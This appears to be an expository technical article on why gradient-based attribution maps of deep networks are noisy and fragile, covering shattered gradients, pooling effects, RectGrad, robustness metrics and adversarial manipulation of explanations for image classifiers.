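# Why gradient-based explanations of deep networks are fragile, and how propagation rules such as LRP-gamma stabilise them

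## What gradient-based explanations compute and what it means for them to be robust

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. If an image classifier labels a photograph "boat", for example, an attribution method gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the "boat" output. Together, the scores form an attribution map. For images, people usually view the map as a heatmap, often with red for features that raised the output and blue for features that lowered it. Attribution maps help engineers check whether a model relies on sensible evidence or on some accident of its training data. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that this check matters most in applications such as medicine and self-driving cars.

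Many attribution methods compute their scores from the derivative of the output with respect to the input. Derivatives are easy to obtain because every deep-learning library already computes them for training. In deep networks, however, they can be very noisy, and two inputs that look the same and get the same prediction can get quite different scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the backward pass but can replace the derivative with a steadier quantity. LRP-gamma, one version of LRP, does this by favouring positive contributions. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the scores are meant to represent and which of several properties "robust" refers to.

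### From a network to a map

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the activations $a_j$ of the layer below, multiplies them by weights $w_{jk}$, adds a constant $b_k$ (the bias) and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is $\max(0, z)$, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero:

$$a_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

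The lowest layer takes the input features $x_1, \dots, x_d$. The top layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU and outputs one number per class. An explanation is for one of these outputs, written $f(x)$ below, so the same image has separate maps for "boat" and "car".

For a fixed set of active neurons, a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into regions, each with its own weights. These weights change abruptly at the border between two regions, even though the output is continuous there.

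The plain gradient is the list of those weights at the input in question:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule, multiplying by the weight at each connection and by 1 or 0 at each ReLU, and summing over all paths from the feature to the output. Some methods take the absolute value of the result (a "saliency map") or its square. All of these describe how the output would change, not how it came about. For a car detector, as Montavon and colleagues put it, the gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car.

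Gradient × input is an attempt at the latter:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The difference is easiest to see in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy forecast of someone's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds about ten times as much to the forecast if it goes into the second investment. Gradient × input gives \$105,000 and \$10,000, which add up exactly to the forecast of \$115,000. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of an extra dollar while gradient × input measures how much each investment contributes to the total. If the model also had a bias, say a fixed grant of \$5,000, the forecast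 would be \$120,000 but the scores would still sum to \$115,000, since the grant belongs to neither investment.

If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and Montavon and colleagues show that the gradient × input scores then add up exactly to $f(x)$. With biases, the sum can be far from $f(x)$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-neuron example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 but the derivative is 0, so the only feature gets a score of 0.

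Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a repair. The user picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, often a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-neuron example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole output. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points and computes a gradient at each one.

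| Function and input | Output | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ at (100,000, 1,000) | 115,000 | (1.05, 10) | (105,000, 10,000) | (105,000, 10,000) |
| $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (3, 2) | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

The product $x_1x_2$ represents networks that multiply signals, and gradient × input gives it scores that sum to twice the output. The product also shows how much Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from (½, ½) to (0, 1), even though the model and the prediction stay the same.

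The last row shows that scores can add up to the output without matching the effect of removing a feature. The scores (3, 0) sum to 3, yet setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output only from 3 to 2, because the output then depends on $x_2$. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and the other methods they compared, the scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot describe how features interact.

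Relevance propagation instead divides up the value of the chosen output by passing it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron splits the amount it has received, its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, using a formula called the propagation rule. Ideally no relevance is lost or added along the way, a property called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. The relevance that reaches each input feature is its value in the attribution map. The simplest rule reproduces gradient × input in bias-free ReLU networks, so any gain in robustness has to come from choosing a different rule.

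### Three things called robustness

Papers in this field use "robust" and "stable" for at least three properties, and a method can have one of them without the others.

One kind of robustness is a lack of noise within a single map. Suppose two features share an output of 1. The scores (0.6, 0.4) and (50.6, −49.6) both sum to 1, but in the second pair two large numbers nearly cancel, so a small relative error in either would swamp the total. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) measures this by the ratio of the size of the list of scores to the size of the output it explains. If relevance is conserved, a small ratio means little amplification and, usually, a smooth heatmap. From here on, "stability" refers to this property.

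Another is that the map should change little when the input changes little. Montavon and colleagues quantify it by the largest value, over pairs of inputs, of

$$\frac{\|R(x) - R(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

that is, the change in the map divided by the change in the input. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly, already breaks any bound on it. At (1.01, 1.00) gradient × input gives (1.01, 0), and at (1.00, 1.01) it gives (0, 1.01). The output is 1.01 both times, while all the credit has moved from one feature to the other. The ratio here is about 143, and it grows without limit as the two points close in on the diagonal. A related measure, max-sensitivity, looks for the largest change in the map within a fixed distance of one input.

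Such changes can also happen unintentionally. When Montavon and colleagues slid a handwritten "2" across the field of view of a digit classifier, the output varied little, but the scores from gradient-based methods changed a lot. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reports the same mismatch over consecutive video frames of a weightlifter and attributes it to shattered gradients, meaning that gradients at nearby inputs become less correlated as networks get deeper.

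Deliberate changes to an image are a harder test than random ones. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if someone can construct an image that looks the same as the original and keeps its predicted label, yet gets a substantially different map. They search for the change that alters the map most without moving any pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. For comparison, they also shift every pixel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. The random shifts show what to expect from ordinary measurement error, but only the search tests robustness to an adversary, and a method that passes the random test may still fail the search.

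The remaining property concerns changes to the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can alter a network to produce almost any map they like without changing its class probabilities on any of the data. Two networks that compute the same function everywhere have the same gradients, but the altered network only has to match the original on the data. Its gradients can differ because they also depend on its outputs just beside the data, in directions that no real image takes. Weight randomisation, a separate test, also changes the model but destroys its predictions, so a good map should change in that test.

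### Rank correlation, top-k overlap and pixel-flipping

Most studies measure how much two maps differ by comparing how they rank the features. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With four features, swapping the top two gives 0.8.

A high rank correlation between two maps can be misleading. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) re-examined a report by Adebayo and colleagues that Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits hardly changed when the network's weights were replaced with random ones, with rank correlations near 1. Nearly 80% of the pixels in these images are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients scores them exactly zero for any network, and these shared zeros raise the correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers correlate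 above 0.8 if half their entries are set to zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and when they kept the signs of the scores instead of taking absolute values, it fell to zero. Even the 0.4 was mostly an artefact, because both maps contain the image itself as a factor, as gradient × input maps also do.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features in one map that are also among the k highest in the other. Ghorbani and colleagues use the top 1,000 pixels. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the top half of the words in each sentence. The two scores need different chance baselines, because two unrelated rankings share half of their top halves on average but only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The text study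 also sets negative rank correlations to zero before averaging, so its averages are not directly comparable with averages that keep the negative values.

Neither measure tests whether a map is correct. The usual test for that is pixel-flipping, which measures faithfulness, or how well the map predicts the change in output when features are removed. Pixel-flipping removes features one at a time, highest score first, and records the output after each removal. If the highest-scoring features are the ones that matter, the output falls quickly and the area under the output curve is small.

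*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) generalised this from single pixels to regions and reported the area over the curve, so that higher is better. In the notation of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), slightly simplified, the score after $L$ steps is

$$\text{AOPC}_L = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

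where $x^{(k)}$ is the image with its $k$ top-ranked regions overwritten. The main experiments used blocks of 9 × 9 pixels, filled them with random values, and averaged over fillings and images. As a small example, take an image with two regions and an output of 10, which drops to 1 when both are gone. If removing the top-ranked region first brings the output down to 4, the score is (0 + 6 + 9)/3 = 5. The opposite ranking, under which the output only slips to 9 at first, scores 3.3.

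Pixel-flipping has its own weaknesses. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that an image with blocks of noise is unlike the training data, so the output may drop for that reason alone. The ranking of methods can also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect AI-generated images, found that one family of methods had an advantage when the filling was a blur but a disadvantage when it was the average colour. The ranking can also depend on how many pixels are removed. On one digit, Ancona and colleagues found that removing pixels in order of their individual effects changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following Integrated Gradients had changed it more.

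### Why a robust map can be worthless

A map that gives every feature the same score has no noise and does not change with the input or the model, so it is perfectly robust, but it explains nothing. Maeß and colleagues make this point, and it also applies to any other fixed pattern. For example, a map that always highlights the centre of the image will have a rank correlation of 1 and full top-k overlap under every attack.

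Faithfulness tests can catch such a map. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* included a centre map among its controls, and on fully synthetic images, removing the centre moved the classifier's output less than removing a random region. But the same map could do rather well on photographs with one large object in the middle, since deleting the object will lower almost any class score. So we also need to test class sensitivity, which is how much the map changes when we explain a different output of the same network. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, and the network uses different pixels for each, the maps for the two classes should differ.

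A low rank correlation between the maps for two classes is desirable here, but noise can also produce one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that, unless two maps are expected to rank features in opposite orders, their expected rank correlation is lowest when the ranks are unrelated, as they are for random scores. The paper is about weight randomisation, but the arithmetic is the same for comparing two classes. A noisy gradient map may therefore look very class-sensitive, and smoothing may reduce the measured class sensitivity partly by removing noise. Rank correlation alone cannot distinguish noise from real class sensitivity.

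Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend that studies report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Improving stability need not reduce faithfulness. They cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that averaging a map over nearby inputs lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not make its predictions about the effect of input changes less accurate.

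## Why gradients become noisy as networks get deeper

Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, its gradient is constant within a region and can change only at a border, where a neuron switches on or off. A network with one input and one hidden layer shows the size of the change. If

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i \max(0, x - b_i)$$

then the derivative at $x$ is the sum of the weights $w_i$ of all neurons with $b_i < x$. When $x$ passes $b_i$, the derivative jumps by $w_i$. The output does not jump, because neuron $i$ has an activation of zero at that point.

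In a deeper network, a single neuron can lie on many paths from the input to the output, and all of them open or close together when the neuron switches on or off.

### The tent function

Two ReLU neurons are enough to build a function that goes up and comes down again:

$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - 0.5)$$

Between 0 and 1, the graph of $T$ looks like a tent, rising from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and then falling back to 0 with slope −2. Since the output also lies between 0 and 1, it can serve as the input to another copy of $T$, and every copy adds a layer of two neurons. By the chain rule, each copy multiplies the slope by 2 or −2, so after $L$ copies the slope is $2^L$ or $-2^L$. Because the output stays between 0 and 1, the function can rise or fall over an input interval of length only $1/2^L$ before it changes direction.

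| Copies of T | ReLU neurons | Output range | Slope | Intervals of alternating slope | Width of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | ±2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 to 1 | ±8 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 to 1 | ±1,024 | 1,024 | about 0.001 |

With ten copies, the output at $x = 0.3$ is 0.8 and the derivative is −1,024, so gradient × input gives a score of −307. At $x = 0.2996$ (more exactly, 306.8/1,024), the output is still 0.8, but the derivative is +1,024 and the score is +307. Shifting the input by about 0.0004 therefore reverses the sign of the score without changing the output, and the score is almost 400 times as large in magnitude as the output it is supposed to explain.

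Exponential growth in the number of linear regions is a worst case that needs very particular weights. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives a construction close to the tent with $4^L$ regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, which severely reduces the number of linear pieces. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023) constrains the weights to get $2^d$ regions from $d$ layers, because random weights are highly unlikely to produce that many.

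Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons. The input to a typical neuron crosses the neuron's threshold only a few times along the segment, so each neuron adds a roughly constant number of borders instead of multiplying those already there. They also counted regions in fully connected networks during training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The count was close to the number of neurons at the start and stayed within a small factor of it over 20 passes through the data. A network with 20 neurons would then have something like 20 regions rather than 1,024.

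### Shattered gradients before training

Gradients can become dissimilar much faster than the number of borders grows. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

With one hidden layer, the plot resembles brown noise, the track of a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step. This follows from the formula for the one-layer derivative, in which moving to the right adds one random weight at a time. With 24 layers, the plot resembles white noise, in which every value is independent of its neighbours. Although the inputs are only about 0.016 apart, the derivative at one hardly helps to predict the derivative at the next. This does not require exponentially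 many regions, because the 24-layer network has 4,800 hidden neurons, and even one border per neuron would put up to 19 borders between neighbouring inputs.

The main theorem concerns fully connected networks with $N$ neurons per layer and random weights with mean zero and variance $2/N$, a standard way to initialise ReLU networks. It compares the derivatives at two inputs. It assumes that each input activates half of the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both, as expected if the two activations were independent. Across $L$ layers, the correlation between the two derivatives is then $1/2^L$.

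The proof counts paths. The derivative is the sum of the path weights (the products of the weights along each path) over all active paths. Path weights average zero, and any two different paths are uncorrelated, because each contains at least one weight that the other lacks. Only paths that are active for both inputs therefore contribute to the covariance, and each contributes $(2/N)^L$. A single input has $(N/2)^L$ active paths, while the two inputs share $(N/4)^L$ co-active ones, so

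$$\text{variance} = \Big(\frac{N}{2}\Big)^L\Big(\frac{2}{N}\Big)^L = 1, \qquad \text{covariance} = \Big(\frac{N}{4}\Big)^L\Big(\frac{2}{N}\Big)^L = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

The width cancels out, so wider layers do not help. In the tent network, the gradient both grows and changes sign with depth, but here its variance stays at 1, so its typical size is constant and only the agreement between gradients at different inputs disappears.

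The ½ in this result is the share of one input's active neurons that are also active for the other input. If the share is $c$, the same calculation gives a correlation of $c^L$. Two nearly identical images will have a $c$ close to 1, but their gradients may still differ considerably in a deep network. Over 50 layers, $c = 0.99$ gives a correlation of 0.61 and $c = 0.9$ gives 0.005.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input to have mean zero and unit variance across a batch of examples, has a large effect on $c$. Balduzzi and colleagues found that with batch normalisation, both inputs in a pair activated a neuron about a quarter of the time, as the theorem assumes. Without it, this proportion rose with depth, and by layer 50 the neurons were either always on or always off. A neuron that never switches creates no borders, so the theorem probably overstates the loss of correlation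 in plain networks without normalisation.

Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A skip connection lets paths bypass the layer and is always open for both inputs. Without batch normalisation, it contributes 1 to both the variance and the covariance at each layer, while the route through the layer contributes 1 to the variance and ½ to the covariance. Over $L$ layers the variance is $2^L$ and the covariance $(3/2)^L$, so the correlation still decays exponentially, as $(3/4)^L$. If the network also has batch normalisation and multiplies each layer's own contribution by a factor $\beta$ before adding it, the correlation falls only as about $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. This approximation is accurate only when $\beta^2 L$ is large. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $L = 100$ it gives 1, while the exact calculation gives 0.7. The last two rows below use the exact calculation.

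| Untrained network | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | 0.06 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In two-layer networks, the gradients at 256 random images formed visible clusters. Without skip connections, the clusters quickly disappeared as the networks got deeper, but in a residual network with $\beta = 0.1$ they remained at 50 layers.

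"The Shattered Gradients Problem" studied training rather than explanation, and tested whether shattering makes deep networks hard to train. It used pairs of ReLUs with weights of opposite sign, so that each layer initially computes $W\max(0,x) - W\max(0,-x) = Wx$. Such a network starts out linear, with the same gradient for every input. Without skip connections, it trained about as well as a residual network at depths up to nearly 200 layers, where an ordinary ReLU network did worse than a linear model.

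### How much of this survives training

The theorems describe random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The theorems also don't directly explain a noisy heatmap, because they compare one derivative at two inputs, whereas a heatmap shows many derivatives at one input. In an untrained, fully connected network, the derivatives for two different pixels have no path in common, so by the same argument they are uncorrelated, and the map looks like random speckle at any depth. Depth instead changes how closely the speckle at one input resembles the speckle at the next.

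Trained networks do have rapidly changing gradients. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tested a trained image classifier on images along a straight line from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The classifier was right at every step, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel swung widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. They conjectured that these "essentially meaningless local variations" cause the visible noise in gradient maps. Their example covers only one pixel of one image, but the weightlifter video that Samek and colleagues used also shows rapidly changing gradients in VGG-16, another image classifier.

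In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) added noise to one input of a trained regional weather model and examined the gradient map for its rain forecast around Paris. The noise caused a relative prediction error of only about 1%, but it moved the high scores to different places on the map. They attribute this partly to ReLU neurons that are just below their threshold. Noise pushes some of these neurons over the threshold, which opens paths through the network that were closed before.

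None of these examples varies the depth of the network, so they cannot show that depth is responsible. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks of different depths and measured how much of each gradient map consists of high spatial frequencies, or sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Depth made little difference, while batch normalisation made the maps considerably noisier. Skip connections had only a slight effect. The researchers note that this is hard to reconcile with the finding that skip connections reduce shattering.

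This is weaker evidence against the shattering account than it looks. Most of the networks had only three to five layers, and the measure describes noise within one map rather than agreement between maps. The path argument shows that noise within a map need not depend on depth, even before training. The same experiments do support the idea that the kinks in ReLU matter. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same architecture with a smoothed ReLU, the average spatial frequency of the maps fell by about half.

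The discoverers of shattering expected training to reduce it. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked the number of region borders close to the data during training. In networks without batch normalisation, the number usually fell at first, rose while the network was fitting its training examples, and fell again long after test accuracy had levelled off. By then many of the borders had moved towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, leaving larger linear regions around the examples. The peak was higher in deeper networks.

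The late fall in the number of borders was weaker with batch normalisation, and it did not happen in an 18-layer residual network trained on the full ImageNet dataset, where the number kept rising. If border counts are a fair guide, the expectation seems right for some networks after very long training but wrong for at least one ordinary image classifier. They may not be a fair guide, since they don't measure how much the gradient changes at each border.

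The training objective also affects gradient noise, so two networks of the same depth can have quite different amounts of it. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed examples, tends to give sparser gradient maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives such an effect for two-layer ReLU networks under a related form of regularisation.

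A direct test would be to train networks that differ only in depth and measure the correlation between their gradients at nearby images. Such measurements are still lacking. It is well established that gradients in trained networks fluctuate, but the exponential law is supported only for networks at initialisation.

### Noise from pooling and strides

Max-pooling is a simpler source of some of the noise. Convolutional networks often use it to shrink the image, keeping only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, the whole gradient for a window goes to the position that held the largest value. If a window contains 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 and its output has a gradient of 1, max-pooling passes back 1, 0, 0 and 0, whereas average-pooling would pass back ¼ to each position. If noise raises one of the 0.8s above 0.9, the whole gradient moves there. Essafouri and colleagues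 propose this as the other mechanism behind the shifts in their weather maps.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the frequency content of the gradient at successive layers of a 50-layer residual network and found that it jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so the architecture produces it even without training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed the gradient's frequency content. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still gives pooling as the likely reason gradient-based maps do poorly on convolutional networks.

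Even a purely linear layer, with no ReLUs to switch on or off, can produce noise. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a convolution that moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2) with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel meets only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every four and +1 at the rest, in a regular grid. This pattern looks like noise and reflects nothing in the image, but it is the same for every input, so it would score as perfectly robust on a test that compares maps at nearby inputs.

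It is still unclear whether this noise carries any information. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the output responds to small input changes. The error was very close to that of the full gradient, which suggests that the high frequencies contribute little even to local predictions. However, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

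### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2019) objects that researchers had built many attribution methods on the discontinuity explanation without testing it rigorously. It proposes that gradient maps are noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. A patch of background can push a neuron above its threshold just as an object can, and the gradient then flows back through that neuron to the background pixels, whether or not they matter for the prediction.

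They tested this in three steps. First, they replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. The patch was useless for classification and the test accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient on the patch was not zero. Next, they took 100 correctly classified images, marked the object and background in each, and deleted activations inside the network in random order. Deleting object activations reduced the lead of the correct class much more than deleting background ones. Finally, they inspected the activations of individual layers and found that the network kept object and background features at similar rates.

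The argument depends mostly on its last step, which is only a visual impression because Kim and colleagues left counting the activations to future work. The patch experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the version they used to compare attribution methods, the patch was identical in every image, so it acted like a bias and the network had no reason to learn to ignore it. Changing the patch might change the output, in which case a nonzero gradient there is correct. The gradient would be misleading only as a measure of what the network uses to tell classes apart.

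Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, changes the backward pass. Suppose a neuron has activation $a_i$ and the gradient arriving at it from above is $g_i$. Ordinary backpropagation passes $g_i$ on whenever the neuron is active. RectGrad passes on

$$g_i \ \text{ if } a_i g_i > \tau, \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

RectGrad sets the threshold $\tau$ to a percentile of the products $a_i g_i$ in the layer, usually the 98th. For example, if a layer has activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the output is $a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$, the products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. A threshold that keeps only one neuron therefore selects the second. The fourth neuron has the largest gradient but contributes nothing because it is inactive. The third has a larger effect than the second, but RectGrad discards it because it lowers the output.

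To evaluate the method, Kim and colleagues removed pixels from all CIFAR-10 images according to their scores, retrained the network and recorded its accuracy. One test removed the highest-scoring pixels, which should hurt accuracy, and the other removed the lowest-scoring pixels, which should not. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Method | Highest-scoring pixels removed: area under accuracy curve | Lowest-scoring pixels removed: area over accuracy curve |
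|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |
| Gradient × input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| Plain gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Random scores | 0.556 | 0.444 |

The plain gradient did no better than random scores in either test. RectGrad was clearly ahead at identifying pixels the network could do without, but its lead over gradient × input in the other test was tiny. Both tests involve retraining, so they measure which pixels are useful to a new network, which is not quite the same as which pixels the original network used.

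The result also doesn't settle which explanation of the noise is right. Thresholding contributions removes background features, but it would also block many of the paths that open when a neuron barely activates. Depth also matters in the irrelevant-features account. When Kim and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through a large ImageNet classifier, the background scores were fairly small in the upper layers and grew with each multiplication on the way to the input. Thresholding only the finished map could not reproduce RectGrad's results, which come from thresholding at every layer.

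## How small input changes can alter an explanation but not the prediction

If gradients change quickly from one input to the next, anyone who wants a different attribution map may be able to find one very close to the original image. Ghorbani and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem. For an image $x$ with map $R(x)$, they look for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(R(x),\, R(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i \text{ and the same predicted label}$$

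where $D$ measures how different the two maps are. They tried three versions of $D$. One rewards taking score away from the pixels that originally ranked highest, another rewards moving the map's centre of mass, and the last rewards gathering score in a region of the attacker's choice. The search takes many small steps, each in the direction that increases $D$.

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within a linear region, so a tiny step usually leaves the gradient map unchanged and gives the search no direction. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with the softplus activation, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, a smooth function that approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The images they found also changed the original ReLU network's explanation without changing its prediction.

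"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional classifier, with three attribution methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that propagates differences from a reference input. When every pixel value was randomly shifted up or down by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. Searching for shifts that would change the explanation lowered this overlap and the rank correlation much further, with no change in the label and little change in the network's confidence. In one example, SqueezeNet still recognised a trailer truck, but the high scores had moved to a cloud above it.

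Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, perhaps because it averages gradients along a path instead of relying on a single point. The attacks also worked against Deep Taylor Decomposition, a propagation method closely related to LRP, in a smaller run on 100 images.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in the map's centre of mass matched the change they saw better than overlap or rank correlation did. By that measure, random noise had little effect. It disturbed small patches of the map but left the overall shape largely intact, whereas the perturbations found by the searches moved the whole map.

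### Why large images are more vulnerable

To explain the effect, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient by

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so no change to the input can alter the gradient. The simplest model that is vulnerable applies a smooth nonlinear function $g$ to a weighted sum, $f(x) = g(w^\top x)$. In this model, the derivative for every feature changes by the same relative amount:

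$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top \delta$$

An attacker makes $w^\top\delta$ as large as possible by shifting each feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the weight vector has length 1 and its $d$ entries all have the same absolute value, that value is $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the total effect is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The effect therefore grows with the square root of the number of features, although no feature moves by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect than a shift found by search, because most of the terms cancel when the signs are random, and $w^\top\delta$ has a typical size of $\epsilon$ however many features there are.

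But this model cannot account for a changed heatmap. All of its derivatives grow or shrink by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The input change that affects the gradient most also affects the output most, so an attacker could not change the gradient without changing the output.

Two units are enough to remove both restrictions. Suppose one unit reads the left half of an image and the other reads the right half:

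$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v^\top x)^2$$

Again, $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and weights of equal size. If both weighted sums are 1, the output is 1 and the derivatives are equally large in both halves. If the left sum rises to 1.4 and the right sum falls to 0.2, the output is (1.96 + 0.04)/2, which is still 1, but the derivatives on the left are now seven times as large as those on the right.

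In a 224 × 224 colour image, each half contains 75,264 values. Lowering the right sum by 0.8 means shifting each value by only $0.8/\sqrt{75{,}264} \approx 0.003$ on a scale of 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. In a 32 × 32 image, the shift would be about five levels.

In real networks, the explanation also seems able to change without the prediction changing. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe the two as orthogonal. The maps for these small images were also harder to alter than those for ImageNet, as the argument implies. But the CIFAR-10 images went through a different network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image size.

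### Imposing a chosen map

An attacker can also choose what the new map looks like. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for a barely visible change that makes the map match a given target while keeping all the network's outputs nearly constant. In the paper's opening example, the map of the altered image contains a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated.

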